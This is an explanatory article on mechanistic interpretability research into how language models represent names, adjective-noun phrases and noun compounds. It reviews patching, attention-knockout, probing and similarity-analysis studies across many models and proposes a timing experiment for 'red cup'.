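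Averaging the vectors at all the name's tokens made the name easier to reproduce. In Phi-2, averaging them before the first layer raised exact matches from 33 to 51 per cent, although the average does not preserve token order and "ITALY" could come out as "YALIT". The last token's vector from the middle layers did better, at 64 per cent.

Averaging had the opposite effect on facts. The researchers trained a linear map from the vector of a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, to the vector of its country. The map worked best with the unaltered vector at the last token and worse with the average. The wording of a name is therefore spread over its positions, while facts about the thing named are concentrated at the end. Whether the last token is enough for a task depends on whether the task requires the wording or the facts.

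### From "Iron Man" to "purple stapler"

A name can have the same grammar as an ordinary phrase. "Roman Republic" is an adjective followed by its head noun, just like "red car". But the tokens that Geva and colleagues found at the end of "Roman Republic" include "Augustus" and "Caesar", associations that come from many texts about the republic. A model that has never seen the phrase "purple stapler" has no such associations for it, so any information it has about a purple stapler must come from "purple" and "stapler".

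The step that joins a first name to a surname could also work for ordinary noun phrases. In the simplified model of Nanda and colleagues, early attention copies the first name to the surname before the MLPs identify the person, so the copying doesn't depend on the name being famous. The same heads might therefore copy "purple" to "stapler". But the researchers tested only the names of real athletes, and Busigin and Pinter found that early attention had a much smaller effect for "the cat" than for words split across tokens.

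The lookup step, which provides the best evidence for composition, is much less likely to carry over to phrases like "purple stapler" and "red cube". The vector at "Man" has to depend on the combination because neither word alone implies Ultron. For "purple stapler" or "red cube", a plain sum of the two words' vectors would be enough to answer most questions about the object.

As a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences. Phi-2 could reproduce only 9 per cent of these from the last token's vector, against 65 per cent of names. Most random sequences aren't phrases, so the control doesn't show how well the model would handle "purple stapler", which is unfamiliar like a random sequence but meaningful like a name. Its result could fall anywhere between the two. Reproducing the exact wording is also a stricter test than recovering the colour.

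Reading the last position is also more useful for names than for descriptive phrases. Iron Man's connection to Marvel isn't available at "Iron", so later layers have to find it at "Man" or work it out again. The colour of a purple stapler is available at "purple" in every layer, so when a later question asks about colour, the model can read it there even if early attention has copied it to "stapler".

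## Adjective and noun: timing when the noun comes to carry its modifier

To find out whether a model uses a copy of the colour at the noun, researchers can change the colour at one position at a time and record the layers in which the change still affects the answer. Here is a prompt for such an experiment:

The chef took the red cup and the blue plate. The colour of the cup is

The plate is there so that the model can't succeed by repeating the only colour in the text.

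### The timing experiment

The experimenter runs the prompt once with "red" and once with "green", and saves every vector from the green run. Both colours should be single tokens, so that the other words keep their positions, and the model should answer both versions correctly. Green is a better replacement than blue because it doesn't appear in the original prompt. If the model outputs "green" after a patch, the colour must have come from the patch, whereas "blue" could mean that the model gave the plate's colour instead of the cup's.

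The experimenter then repeats the red run many times, each time replacing one vector with its counterpart from the green run. One series of patches covers the position of "red", at the input, then after layer 1, after layer 2 and so on. Another series covers the first "cup". Many patches will weaken the answer without changing it, so it helps to measure d, the score for "green" minus the score for "red" at the end of the prompt:

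effect = (d(patched) − d(red run)) / (d(green run) − d(red run))

Suppose d is −5 in the red run and 5 in the green run. A patch that raises it from −5 to −1 has an effect of 4/10, or 40 per cent.

Patching "red" at the input is the same as changing the word, so the effect must be 100 per cent. Patching "cup" at the input cannot have any effect, because the token is the same in both runs. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen in later layers of a 32-layer model that collects the colour at the noun.

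| Patch applied | Effect at "red" | Effect at first "cup" | Effect at final "is" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the input | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After layer 2 | 85% | 10% | 0% |
| After layer 4 | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| After layer 8 | 10% | 85% | 0% |
| After layer 16 | 0% | 60% | 35% |
| After layer 24 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

A patch at "red" after layer 4 cannot change what other positions read there in the first four layers. The effect at "red" therefore measures how much of the colour's influence has not yet left that position, while the effect at "cup" measures how much has arrived there and not yet moved on. In this example, most of the transfer from adjective to noun happens between layers 2 and 8.

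The effect at "cup" falls again in later layers because the colour has by then reached the end of the prompt. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift for prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". Patches worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. The nouns in these prompts have no adjectives, so the result supports only the last stage of the invented table.

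### Three possible outcomes

The colour could move to the noun, as in the table. Later positions could instead read it from both "red" and "cup". Or the model could read its answer directly from "red". Patches at "red" would then keep their full effect until the question's tokens had read the colour, and patches at "cup" would do almost nothing.

Here is what each possibility predicts for patches after layer 8, before the question has read the colour, and for two attention knockouts:

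| Intervention | Colour moves to the noun | Colour is in both places | Answer comes from the adjective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch "red" | Little effect | Partial effect | Almost full effect |
| Patch "cup" | Almost full effect | Partial effect | Little effect |
| Patch both | Almost full effect | Almost full effect | Almost full effect |
| Block "cup" from reading "red" in every layer | Model fails | Some loss or none | No change |
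| Block everything after "cup" from reading "red" | No change | Some loss or none | Model fails |

A probe can't distinguish between these outcomes, because it might find the colour at "cup" in all three.

Patching the noun gives stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the model normally reads the colour from the noun either. If patching "cup" changes the answer to "green", the vector at "cup" must contain the colour, since the two runs differed in nothing else, and later layers must be able to respond to it. But the patched run has green at "cup" and red at "red", a conflict that never occurs in normal text. The answer shows which position has more influence when the two disagree. In an ordinary run they agree, and the model might take the colour from "red" without using the copy at "cup".

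Blocking attention avoids this conflict. The experimenter uses the original red prompt and stops "cup" from attending to "red" in every layer, but lets all later positions attend to "red" as usual. If the model can no longer name the colour, it normally depends on the copy at the noun, whereas if it still answers "red", it can do so without that copy.

Blocking this one connection cuts "cup" off from the colour completely, which is unusual for such a block. The phrase has only two words, so no token stands between "red" and "cup" to relay the colour, and the causal mask stops "cup" from attending to later tokens.

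One ambiguity remains, because a model might use the copy of "red" stored at "cup" by default and read "red" directly only when that copy is missing. The opposite block tests for this by letting "cup" read "red" but stopping every later position from doing so. If the model still answers correctly under either block alone but fails under both, it has two working routes to the color.

Blocking attention can also provide a second estimate of the timing. If the experimenter blocks attention from "cup" to "red" only from layer 9 onwards and the answer doesn't change, the noun had already received the necessary information by layer 8. This is a useful check on the estimate from patching because it doesn't depend on vectors from another run. Blocking attention from "cup" to "The" instead would show whether any damage comes simply from disturbing the noun's attention.

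### Where the colour might go instead

A falling effect at "red" shows that information about the colour has reached other positions, but not which ones. One candidate is the token after the noun. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the information connecting a name with its attribute was stored at both the name and the following token, so they always patched the two together. In the cup prompt, the following token is "and", so an experimenter who patches only "cup" could underestimate how much information the model has gathered by the end of the phrase.

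The second "cup", in the question, matters too. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar task in which a model must say which box contains an item, such as medicine. Stopping the end of the prompt from reading "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, cut accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. Stopping it from reading the token after "medicine" as well cut accuracy to 8 per cent. So the model seems to look up the right box at the question's "medicine" and pass the result on. In the cup prompt, the model may likewise retrieve the colour from the first "cup" at the second, and blocking only the final "is" from reading the first "cup" would not block that route.

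Such detours can hide most of the effect of blocking a direct connection. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a model had to choose a verb form that agreed with an earlier noun. Blocking only the direct connection from the verb's position to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent, while blocking every token's connection to the noun had a significant effect.

The vector at "cup" also contains information about order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction in the vectors that records where an entity comes in a list, and changing a vector along that direction made the model attach a different attribute to the entity. If an experimenter patched in the vector at "cup" from "the blue plate and the green cup", a changed answer could mean that the patch had carried over "second object" and made the model use the wrong colour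 word. The red and green runs avoid this problem because the cup comes first in both.

### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) studied real adjective-noun pairs but didn't patch individual positions. They used ambiguous nouns whose meaning depends on the modifier before them, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the two vectors for "lamb" in Pythia models and compared it with people's ratings of how closely related the two uses are.

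The sentences differ only in the modifier, so any difference between the vectors at "lamb" must come from it. The distances between those vectors explained 15 per cent of the variance in the human ratings in the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52 per cent in the 410-million-parameter model, and 60 per cent in the best model (6.9 billion). Rivière and Trott put the agreement between people at 64 per cent on the same scale.

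This is good evidence that information about the modifier reaches the noun's position in ordinary phrases, but little evidence that the model combines the two meanings. Two modifiers that suggest the lamb is meat, such as "marinated" and "roasted", are already more alike than "marinated" and "friendly". Copying the modifier's vector and adding it to "lamb" could therefore produce much of the match with human ratings, even if the model never determined which kind of lamb the sentence was about.

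To find how information from the modifier reaches the noun, Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that attend from the noun to its modifier. In the smallest model, a head in layer 3 gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76, but it was mainly a previous-token head. When the researchers inserted words to make "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that still attended to the modifier when other words separated it from the noun, and some of them also attended to disambiguating verbs and nouns. Most of this model's heads with unusually high attention to the modifier were in layers 1 to 4 of 24.

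They then disabled the selected heads by zeroing the matrices that determine where a head attends. In the smallest model, this removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling six heads lowered the explained variance by only 0.001 more than disabling six control heads, with no detectable difference in the layer that matched human ratings best.

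The contrast is probably due to redundancy, since the larger model has 16 times as many heads. The intervention was also milder than an attention knockout. When these matrices are set to zero, a head's attention no longer depends on the words, but the head can still pass on some information from the modifier. So the small effect doesn't show that the representation of "lamb" depends little on "marinated". Blocking attention from "lamb" to "marinated" in every head would test this directly.

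The timing for "red cup" in a large model is still an inference. In Busigin and Pinter's tests on words split in two, Pythia had transferred most of the information by layers 1 to 3, and many of the heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated" are at a similar depth. The first few layers are therefore a reasonable guess for "red cup" as well. However, early transfer was much weaker for "the cat" than for split words, and an ambiguous noun may need its adjective sooner than "cup" does. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads they studied would do the same for an unambiguous phrase like "marinated pork".

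### A small model that leaves the colour behind

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, combined probes with attention knockouts in models they trained from scratch, and found that a model can solve a colour-and-shape task perfectly without ever copying the colour to the shape. In simplified form, the task was:

Red circle, green triangle. The circle is item A, the triangle is item B. Which item is red?

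The answer is item A. The model had 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 1,000 tokens, with a separate token for every colour, shape and item. In the descriptions, each colour came directly before its shape, as in English.

The researchers trained four versions on text with up to eight objects. All of them learned to use positions as a shortcut. For the example above, the steps are:

1. The question's "red" finds the first "red" and copies its place in the list.
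2. "Circle" in the second sentence finds the first "circle" and copies its place in the list. "Item A" then copies this from "circle".
3. The answer's position picks the item whose place matches the one from the question.

Neither stream needs to encode that the circle is red, only that both words belong to the first pair. Probes couldn't recover the colour at the shape's position in any layer, and blocking the shape from reading its colour did not seriously hurt performance. With more than eight objects, average accuracy dropped to 37.2 per cent, presumably because the models had never learned to handle those later places.

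Buzeta and colleagues then continued training the same models with pictures in place of the written descriptions. They used three different image encoders, each of which turns a picture into a series of vectors for the language model. A red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its place in the sequence no longer identifies it. Finally they returned to text. This time the shape's position did collect the colour from the token before it, and blocking that connection lowered accuracy. The models used the stored colour in one of two ways:

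| | Colour as the key | Shape as the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the description | "Circle" collects "red" | "Circle" collects "red" |
| In the list of items | The second "circle" copies "red" from the first, and "item A" copies it from there | "Item A" copies "circle" |
| In the question | The answer's position copies "red" | "Red" finds the circle marked red and copies "circle" |
| Match | The item marked "red" | The item marked "circle" |

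These models reached 69.5 per cent with more than eight objects. Inserting meaningless tokens between the pairs during text training raised the score from 37.2 to 57.5 per cent, even though those models still relied mainly on position, so the type of matching isn't the only thing that affects the score. Models trained with both images and meaningless tokens did best, at 83.6 per cent.

The image-trained models are a clear case of the colour moving to the noun, because the probes show that it arrives and the knockouts show that the model depends on it there. The text-only models show that a correct answer does not prove either of these. The paper reports the same colour-to-shape step in all twelve image-trained runs, but elsewhere says that one of the twelve failed to train and excludes it from the averages.

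The small models left colours at the adjective, but they were trained on one artificial task, which had no ordinary sentences and did not require them to predict what might follow "red circle". Their result therefore does not show that text-only language models in general do the same. Models trained on natural text can use a noun's modifier in many ways, and the "lamb" experiments show that they do carry it to the noun.

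Buzeta and colleagues also compared three generations of Qwen language models with the versions that accept images. Probes recovered the colour at the shape word's position more easily in the image versions. The researchers judged that knockouts would take too much compute at this size, so the comparison shows a difference in how much colour information reaches that position, but not in whether the models use it. They interpret the text-only versions' lower probe scores as confirmation that those versions rely on position.

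Their own measurements don't fit that interpretation well. On a separate retrieval task, they patched vectors between prompts to estimate whether each model matched entities by content or by position. A ratio above 1 means that content had more influence:

| Generation | Text-only version | Version with images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

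Content already had more influence in every text-only model, and the text-only Qwen 3 relied on it more than the image version of Qwen 2 did. Image training may strengthen this preference, but Qwen doesn't show the complete switch that the small models did. The image versions also had other additional training, so images may not explain the whole difference.

### Matching tags instead of a copied colour

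A language model could avoid the positional shortcut and still leave the colour at "red" by giving related words matching tags, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs. They studied LLaMA-30b with prompts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand. They write the vector of an entity e in the k-th pair as a sum:

vector(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

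Here f(e) identifies the entity and b(k) is the tag. The vector for an attribute such as "France" has the same form, with its own f and b. When a question mentions Alice, the model looks up the country with the matching tag.

To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They used this difference to swap the tags on the two countries without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less, because the model now connected Alice with Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names had the same result, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

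This is strong evidence for tags, but it can't rule out that the model adds information about "red" at "cup". In the main task the name comes before the country, so the causal mask prevents information about "France" from reaching "Alice". Feng and Steinhardt introduce the problem with phrases like "green square", but none of their tasks puts an adjective directly before its noun.

They also found an exception whose word order is closer to that of "red cup". In a multiple-choice task, the prompt listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review to classify. The researchers made a second prompt with the letters swapped, then copied the vectors at the ends of the two lines from one prompt into the other. Although the word "Negative" was the same in both prompts, copying the vectors at "ative" and the space after it was enough to make the model use the other letter almost every time.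 The later tokens therefore carried information about the letter before them, as "cup" might carry information about "red".

The exception came from a different model, the instruction-tuned Tulu-13b, because LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task. The two results therefore show that tags aren't the only method large language models use, but not that a single model switches between methods. Which method they use for "red cup" will remain unknown until someone blocks the noun from reading its adjective.

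### When the context reaches the noun too late

A noun's vector may come to contain the right information too late for the question's tokens to use it. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, argue that this causes some errors of interpretation. They call it a race condition, a computing term for a fault in which two parallel processes finish in the wrong order. If the question's tokens use the vector for "bank" in layer 15, but the model identifies it as a riverbank only in layer 20, those tokens get the earlier version. The model runs each layer only once, so it can't repeat layer 15 with the later version.

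Their prompts gave a clue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", then "I see a bank", and then asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. Other prompts renamed a country's capital or indicated a person's gender. The researchers inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia to make the task harder, and accuracy fell sharply. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got two opposite questions right, so guessing would score 25 per cent. For most experiments, they used gemma-2-9b-it and chose the number of unrelated sentences that brought accuracy closest to 50 per cent.

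Blocking attention to the clue in five layers at a time reduced accuracy only when those layers were in the first half of the model. The logit lens began to separate correct from incorrect answers at about layer 20, near the middle. So context seems able to affect the answer only in a limited range of layers. This doesn't establish that the context travels through the noun, because the researchers blocked every other token, including those in the question, from attending to the clue.

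Lepori and colleagues examined the noun itself, using Patchscopes to have the model describe the vector at "bow" in a text about ribbons. The model described a bow and arrow at layers 0 and 6, and a decorative knot at layer 8. The right meaning tended to appear later when the text included distracting sentences, and was more likely never to appear when the model answered incorrectly.

They then replaced the noun's vector with the one from a run without distractions, which made the model more accurate. Backpatching, which takes the noun's vector from a later layer and puts it into an earlier layer of the same prompt, also improved accuracy, by more than 30 points for the ambiguous nouns. Keeping the inserted vector fixed through the layers in between worked about as well, so the improvement comes mostly from having the information earlier rather than from extra processing. Random changes to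 the vector helped only slightly.

The 30-point gain is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any worked. No single combination came close to that improvement. Backpatching also illustrates why a patch can't show where a model normally reads its information. Backpatching makes the right meaning of "bank" available at an earlier layer than in an ordinary run.

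The evidence supports the race account for clues in another sentence, but an adjective is much closer to its noun. The evidence from split words and from "bank" would suggest that information about "red" reaches "cup" in the first few layers, and that information moves from "cup" to the question in the middle layers. If so, the colour should arrive in plenty of time. The timing experiment could check this by comparing prompts the model answers correctly with those it gets wrong. On the race account, the effect at "cup" should rise later in the prompts with wrong answers. If it rises at the same time in both, the errors must have another cause, such as confusing the cup with the plate.

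### Modifiers after the noun

If "red" is changed to "green" in "the cup with red dots", patching "cup" must have exactly zero effect in every layer, because the noun comes before the adjective. This is a useful check on the patching code, but it also means that some pairs of sentences in an experiment may be unable to show an effect. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, patched ambiguous words layer by layer in three models, and report that differences between a word's vectors in late layers affect the predictions. However, one of their examples pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences are identical up to "bank", so its vector is the same in both and swapping the vectors changes nothing. Their evidence about what the noun carries has to come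 from pairs in which the context comes first.

When the modifier comes last, the model could combine the phrase there instead of at the noun. Feng and Steinhardt tested sentences such as "The square is green" and then asked which shape was green. The model appears to use the same tags for this task as for the names and countries, although a copy of "square" in the vector at "green" would also let it answer from that one position. To test this, they removed the original tags from prompts with three names and three countries, then applied the differences between tags taken from the shape sentences. The model answered 71 per cent correctly, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the country task itself and about 30 per cent for random vectors or none.

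This suggests that the shape and its colour can stay at separate positions and share a tag. But "The square is green" is a whole sentence, and models may treat a phrase like "voiture rouge" differently. A French version of the timing experiment could ask which object is red in two prompts, one with "la tasse rouge" (the red cup) and one with "la carafe rouge" (the red jug), and patch only "rouge" from the jug prompt into the cup prompt. If the answer changed from the cup to the jug, the adjective's position would hold information about its noun. Blocking attention from "rouge" to the noun would then show whether the model normally depends on that information.

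## Compounds and unusual adjectives: a sum of parts or a new meaning

Noun compounds test composition better than phrases like "red car", because a sum of the representations of "red" and "car" is enough to answer most questions about a red car. A kitchen chair is a chair located in a kitchen, and that relation is not part of the meaning of either "kitchen" or "chair" alone.

### Jungle tigers and tiger jungles

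A jungle tiger is a tiger, while a tiger jungle is a jungle. If a model simply added the two nouns' vectors, it would get the same total for both:

jungle + tiger = tiger + jungle

The totals differ if the model transforms the modifier before adding it. Suppose that a vector has four numbers, two for the head noun and two for the modifier. "Jungle" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "tiger" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and a matrix A moves the first two numbers into the last two places. Then:

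jungle tiger = tiger + A · jungle = (0, 1, 1, 0)

tiger jungle = jungle + A · tiger = (1, 0, 0, 1)

An attention head's fixed matrix can serve as A. The head noun and modifier don't need such neatly separated places. The totals for "jungle tiger" and "tiger jungle" differ by (I − A) · (tiger − jungle), where I is the identity matrix, so almost any A will distinguish them.

The result is still a sum, so a model can distinguish a jungle tiger from a tiger jungle without any composition in the sense used here.

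The sum also leaves out how the nouns are related. A jungle tiger lives in a jungle, but a paper tiger, taken literally, is made of paper. Later layers could work out the relation from the two nouns, but if the vector at "tiger" already contains it, the model has done more than store the parts.

### An early test with reversed phrases

An early test of composition relied on word order. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared the similarity of phrase vectors with people's ratings for 3,345 pairs of phrases. Most of the five models they tested, including BERT and RoBERTa, read text in both directions, so a modifier and its head noun can attend to each other. The vectors matched the ratings fairly well, but many similar phrases share words, so a model could score well just by representing those words.

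Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on 410 pairs of phrases with the same words in reverse order. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" as very similar (0.81 out of 1), but "law school" and "school law" as much less similar (0.38). A plain sum would give every pair a similarity of exactly 1, so it could not account for differences in the ratings. The correlations between the models' similarities and people's ratings often fell to about zero, and stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in sentences.

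They tested, among others, the vector at the phrase's last word, since a model might combine the words' meanings there. The reversed pairs are a poor test of that idea. They compare the vector at "school" in "law school" with the vector at "law" in "school law", so the result depends partly on how similar the two nouns are. Averaging the vectors for both words avoids this problem, but the averages also did badly.

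In a second test, a classifier had to recognise paraphrases when every pair shared exactly half its words. For "communication infrastructure", it had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" and reject "data infrastructure". Accuracy was about 60 per cent at best, with chance at 50. However, that example requires only knowing that "communication" is closer to "telecommunications" than to "data", so failing it is weak evidence about composition in particular.

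### Testing for the relation between two nouns

Similarity ratings mix many aspects of meaning. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, tested for one aspect, the relation between the nouns. They used 300 compounds in 60 groups of five, such as this one:

| Compound | Relation | Compared with "mountain breeze" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mountain breeze | located in | |
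| kitchen breeze | located in | Same head, same relation |
| storm breeze | during | Same head, different relation |
| mountain cabin | located in | Same modifier, same relation |
| mountain magazine | about | Same modifier, different relation |

The method, representational similarity analysis, measures how different the vectors are for each pair of compounds in a group. It then correlates those differences with a list that has 0 for pairs with the same relation and 1 for pairs with different relations. A positive correlation means that compounds with the same relation tend to have similar vectors.

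Each group provides nine usable pairs. Two of the six pairs that share a noun have the same relation, as does one of the three that share no noun. The proportion is a third in both cases, so a model can't use repeated words to predict which pairs have the same relation.

The researchers tested BERT (in 25 separately trained copies), RoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, XLNet, a multilingual model and, as a control, a Japanese BERT that was trained on little English. The four English models had higher correlations than the other two, peaking at about 0.2 in RoBERTa. That is low, but the vectors also encode everything else about a breeze or a cabin, so even a model that represented the relation perfectly would score well below 1.

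The Japanese model's correlations were often above zero too, but the meanings of the individual modifiers may explain this. "Mountain" and "kitchen" are both places and "storm" is an event, so vectors for the modifiers alone would already put "mountain breeze" closer to "kitchen breeze" than to "storm breeze".

To check for this, Ormerod and colleagues also gave the models each noun in its own sentence. Instead of "They are war riots", the models received "It is a war" and "They are riots", and the researchers averaged the vectors for the two nouns. In RoBERTa, the compound encoded the relation significantly better than the separate nouns in nine of the 12 layers. XLNet showed no significant difference, so its score may come mostly from the individual nouns.

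RoBERTa's gain shows that reading the nouns together changes their vectors in a way that reflects the relation, but the change could still be a sum of transformed parts. In "war riots" the model can transform "war" as a modifier, as matrix A does above, but in "It is a war" the word is the head noun. A stricter test would fit the best sum of transformed parts and check whether the real vectors encode the relation better than that sum does.

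The position that held information about the relation was less clear. In the main test, the best vector for the English models was either the one for the head noun or the average for the whole compound. Finer data were available for 60 of the compounds, for which 34 people had judged 18 possible relations. In RoBERTa, the head noun's vector best reflected the most popular relation, but the modifier's vector best reflected the full pattern of judgements. So when a model reads in both directions, information about the relation doesn't have to collect at the head noun.

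### Where left-to-right models show the relation

A left-to-right model can't store the relation at the modifier, because it hasn't read the head noun yet. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, adapted the analysis to four such models. They added "and", "but" or "that" after each compound, as in "It is a mountain stream and", and averaged the results for the three. The table gives the highest correlation in any layer:

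| Model | End of modifier | End of head noun | Added word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The scores of 0.08 or 0.09 at the modifier are a useful baseline because they can only come from chance or from similarities between modifiers. Scores are higher at the head noun in every model, but part of each score could come from similarities between head nouns.

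The higher scores after the compound might mean that the model finishes combining the nouns one token later, but the same information could also just be easier to detect there. The vectors at "breeze" and "cabin" differ partly because the words differ, which hides some of the effect of the relation. The added word is the same for every compound, so all the differences at its position come from the context.

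In Llama, the correlation at the added word was already between 0.15 and 0.18 in layers 3 to 5, while at the head noun it was still below 0.09. It rose to 0.13 at the head noun in layer 6 and peaked there in layer 14. So the added word probably doesn't just copy a finished result from the head noun, since it can attend to both nouns itself. In Phi-1, the correlation was higher at the head noun than at the added word in most of the first 14 layers.

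Kendrick and colleagues also compared compounds with separate sentences, using the vectors at the added word. Llama encoded the relation significantly better for compounds in almost every layer, while the other three models did so in only some layers.

Their second experiment gave different results. They trained a linear regression to predict people's judgements on the 18 relations for two compounds it hadn't seen, and counted a success if the predictions matched the judgements better when paired with the correct compounds than when swapped. GPT-2 and DeepSeek did clearly better with compounds than with separate nouns, but the gap was small for Llama and Phi-1. The researchers conclude that Llama and Phi-1 already link single nouns with likely relations.

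That would explain why Llama gained so much from context in the first experiment and so little in the second. A trained regression can pick out the few directions that matter for the relation, while the similarity analysis uses the whole vector. If the average of two separately processed nouns is nearly enough to predict the relation, a sum of the parts contains most of the information the regression needs. With only 60 compounds, though, the regression may miss a relation that depends on the particular pair. Ormerod and colleagues found such mistakes with bidirectional models. Their regression treated "construction equipment" as equipment made of construction, apparently because its training data included "steel equipment".

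### "Red ball" and "red" plus "ball"

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested addition directly. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. For each of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore", they obtained a vector u for the first word, v for the second and w for the compound, then tried to predict w from u and v. Three of their methods were:

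plain sum: u + v

linear fit: A · u + B · v

neural network: f(u, v)

The linear fit uses a separate matrix for each part, so it can distinguish "jungle tiger" from "tiger jungle". The neural network can also respond to particular combinations. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and the actual vector:

| Embedding model | Plain sum | Linear fit | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
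| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.932 |

BERT's scores look good only because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar to each other. In the other three models, even the plain sum was much closer to the right compound than random compounds were to each other. Multiplying the two vectors element by element gave similarities near zero.

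The linear fit beat the neural network in these three models, so there was no sign that being able to represent interactions helps. But the network was small, and at a cosine of 0.914 the part of the vector perpendicular to the prediction still has about 41 per cent of the vector's length (√(1 − 0.914²) ≈ 0.41). That part could contain information about the combination.

Nagar and colleagues then tested adjective-noun phrases. In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was most similar to the vector for "red-colored ball", followed by the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". The sum was more similar to it than the vector for "ball is red-colored", and much more similar than the vector for either "red" or "ball" alone.

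They also found that some words dominate their phrases. In Mistral, phrases with "beige" or "watermelon" stayed close to that word, while those with "brown" or "tree" didn't. Plain addition wouldn't produce this if the two words' vectors had equal length, because their sum would be equally similar to both. But if "beige" dominates almost any noun, a sum that gives it more weight would still explain the result.

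Addition fitted invented compounds such as "zoodough" as well as it fitted real ones. The researchers infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. This doesn't follow, because the models had learned from a lot of text about zoos and dough. Testing the same architecture before training would separate the two explanations. The equal fit is also a little suspicious, because the real compounds include words like "hotdog" and "brainstorm", whose meanings are not simply the sum of their parts. The measure may mainly reflect which words a compound contains, and only weakly what it means.

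These results don't show what information a model represents at a noun's position in a text. An embedding model produces one vector for its whole input, and "red ball" was the whole input. The vector can represent a red ball well even if no information about "red" reached the position of "ball".

### Adding the pieces of a word

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, asked a similar question about vectors inside language models. They took 3,432 words that are single tokens but can also be split into two, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They ran each word and its two pieces through a model separately, then added the pieces' vectors at each layer. Since the sums might lie in a rotated version of the space of whole words, they fitted one rotation on most of the words. They then checked whether the rotated sum for each of the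 other 687 was closest to the right word's vector.

Addition did better than multiplication or absolute difference in all six models. All three operations ignore order, however, so the comparison doesn't include a sum that transforms each piece differently. The models fell into three groups:

| Models | Match between sums and whole words |
| --- | --- |
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | High, including in late layers |
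| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | High early, then lower |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate at the input, then almost none |

Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same groups, so the difference probably arises earlier in training. Addition described words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", better than words without them, such as "limit".

When the researchers ran the two pieces together and then added their vectors, the match became high in Llama's middle layers as well. Peng and colleagues take this as a second method of composition, in which Llama must process both pieces in context before addition works. But experiments on split words suggest that the vector at the last piece may already represent the whole word. If so, the sum could match "limit" because the model has already combined the pieces. The results from running the pieces separately are better evidence about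 addition, and they differ so much between models that a finding from Gemma may not hold for Llama.

### Small elephants and turncoats

Some adjectives seem to need more than addition. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested models on the conclusions that follow from adjective-noun phrases. One of their datasets has three types of inference:

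| Conclusion | Red car | Small elephant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The noun | It is a car: yes | It is an elephant: yes |
| A broader category | It is a vehicle: yes | It is an animal: yes |
| The adjective with the broader category | It is a red vehicle: yes | It is a small animal: no |

In "small elephant", "small" means small for an elephant, so its meaning depends on the noun. A sum can still get this right if "small" shifts every noun's size by the same amount. Suppose one direction in the vector represents size, with the average animal at 0, elephants at 5 and mice at −3. If "small" subtracts 1, a small elephant has a size of 4 and a small mouse −4, so only the mouse comes out as a small animal. A model that stored "small" as a label and later applied it to "animal" without checking the size would wrongly conclude that a small elephant is a small animal.

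A second dataset includes adjectives that can mean the noun doesn't apply. An alleged thief may not be a thief, whereas a new record is still a record. Here too, the vector at "thief" could contain "thief" plus a marker for "alleged", and later layers could use the marker. The model has to combine the two words' meanings at some point, but not necessarily at the noun.

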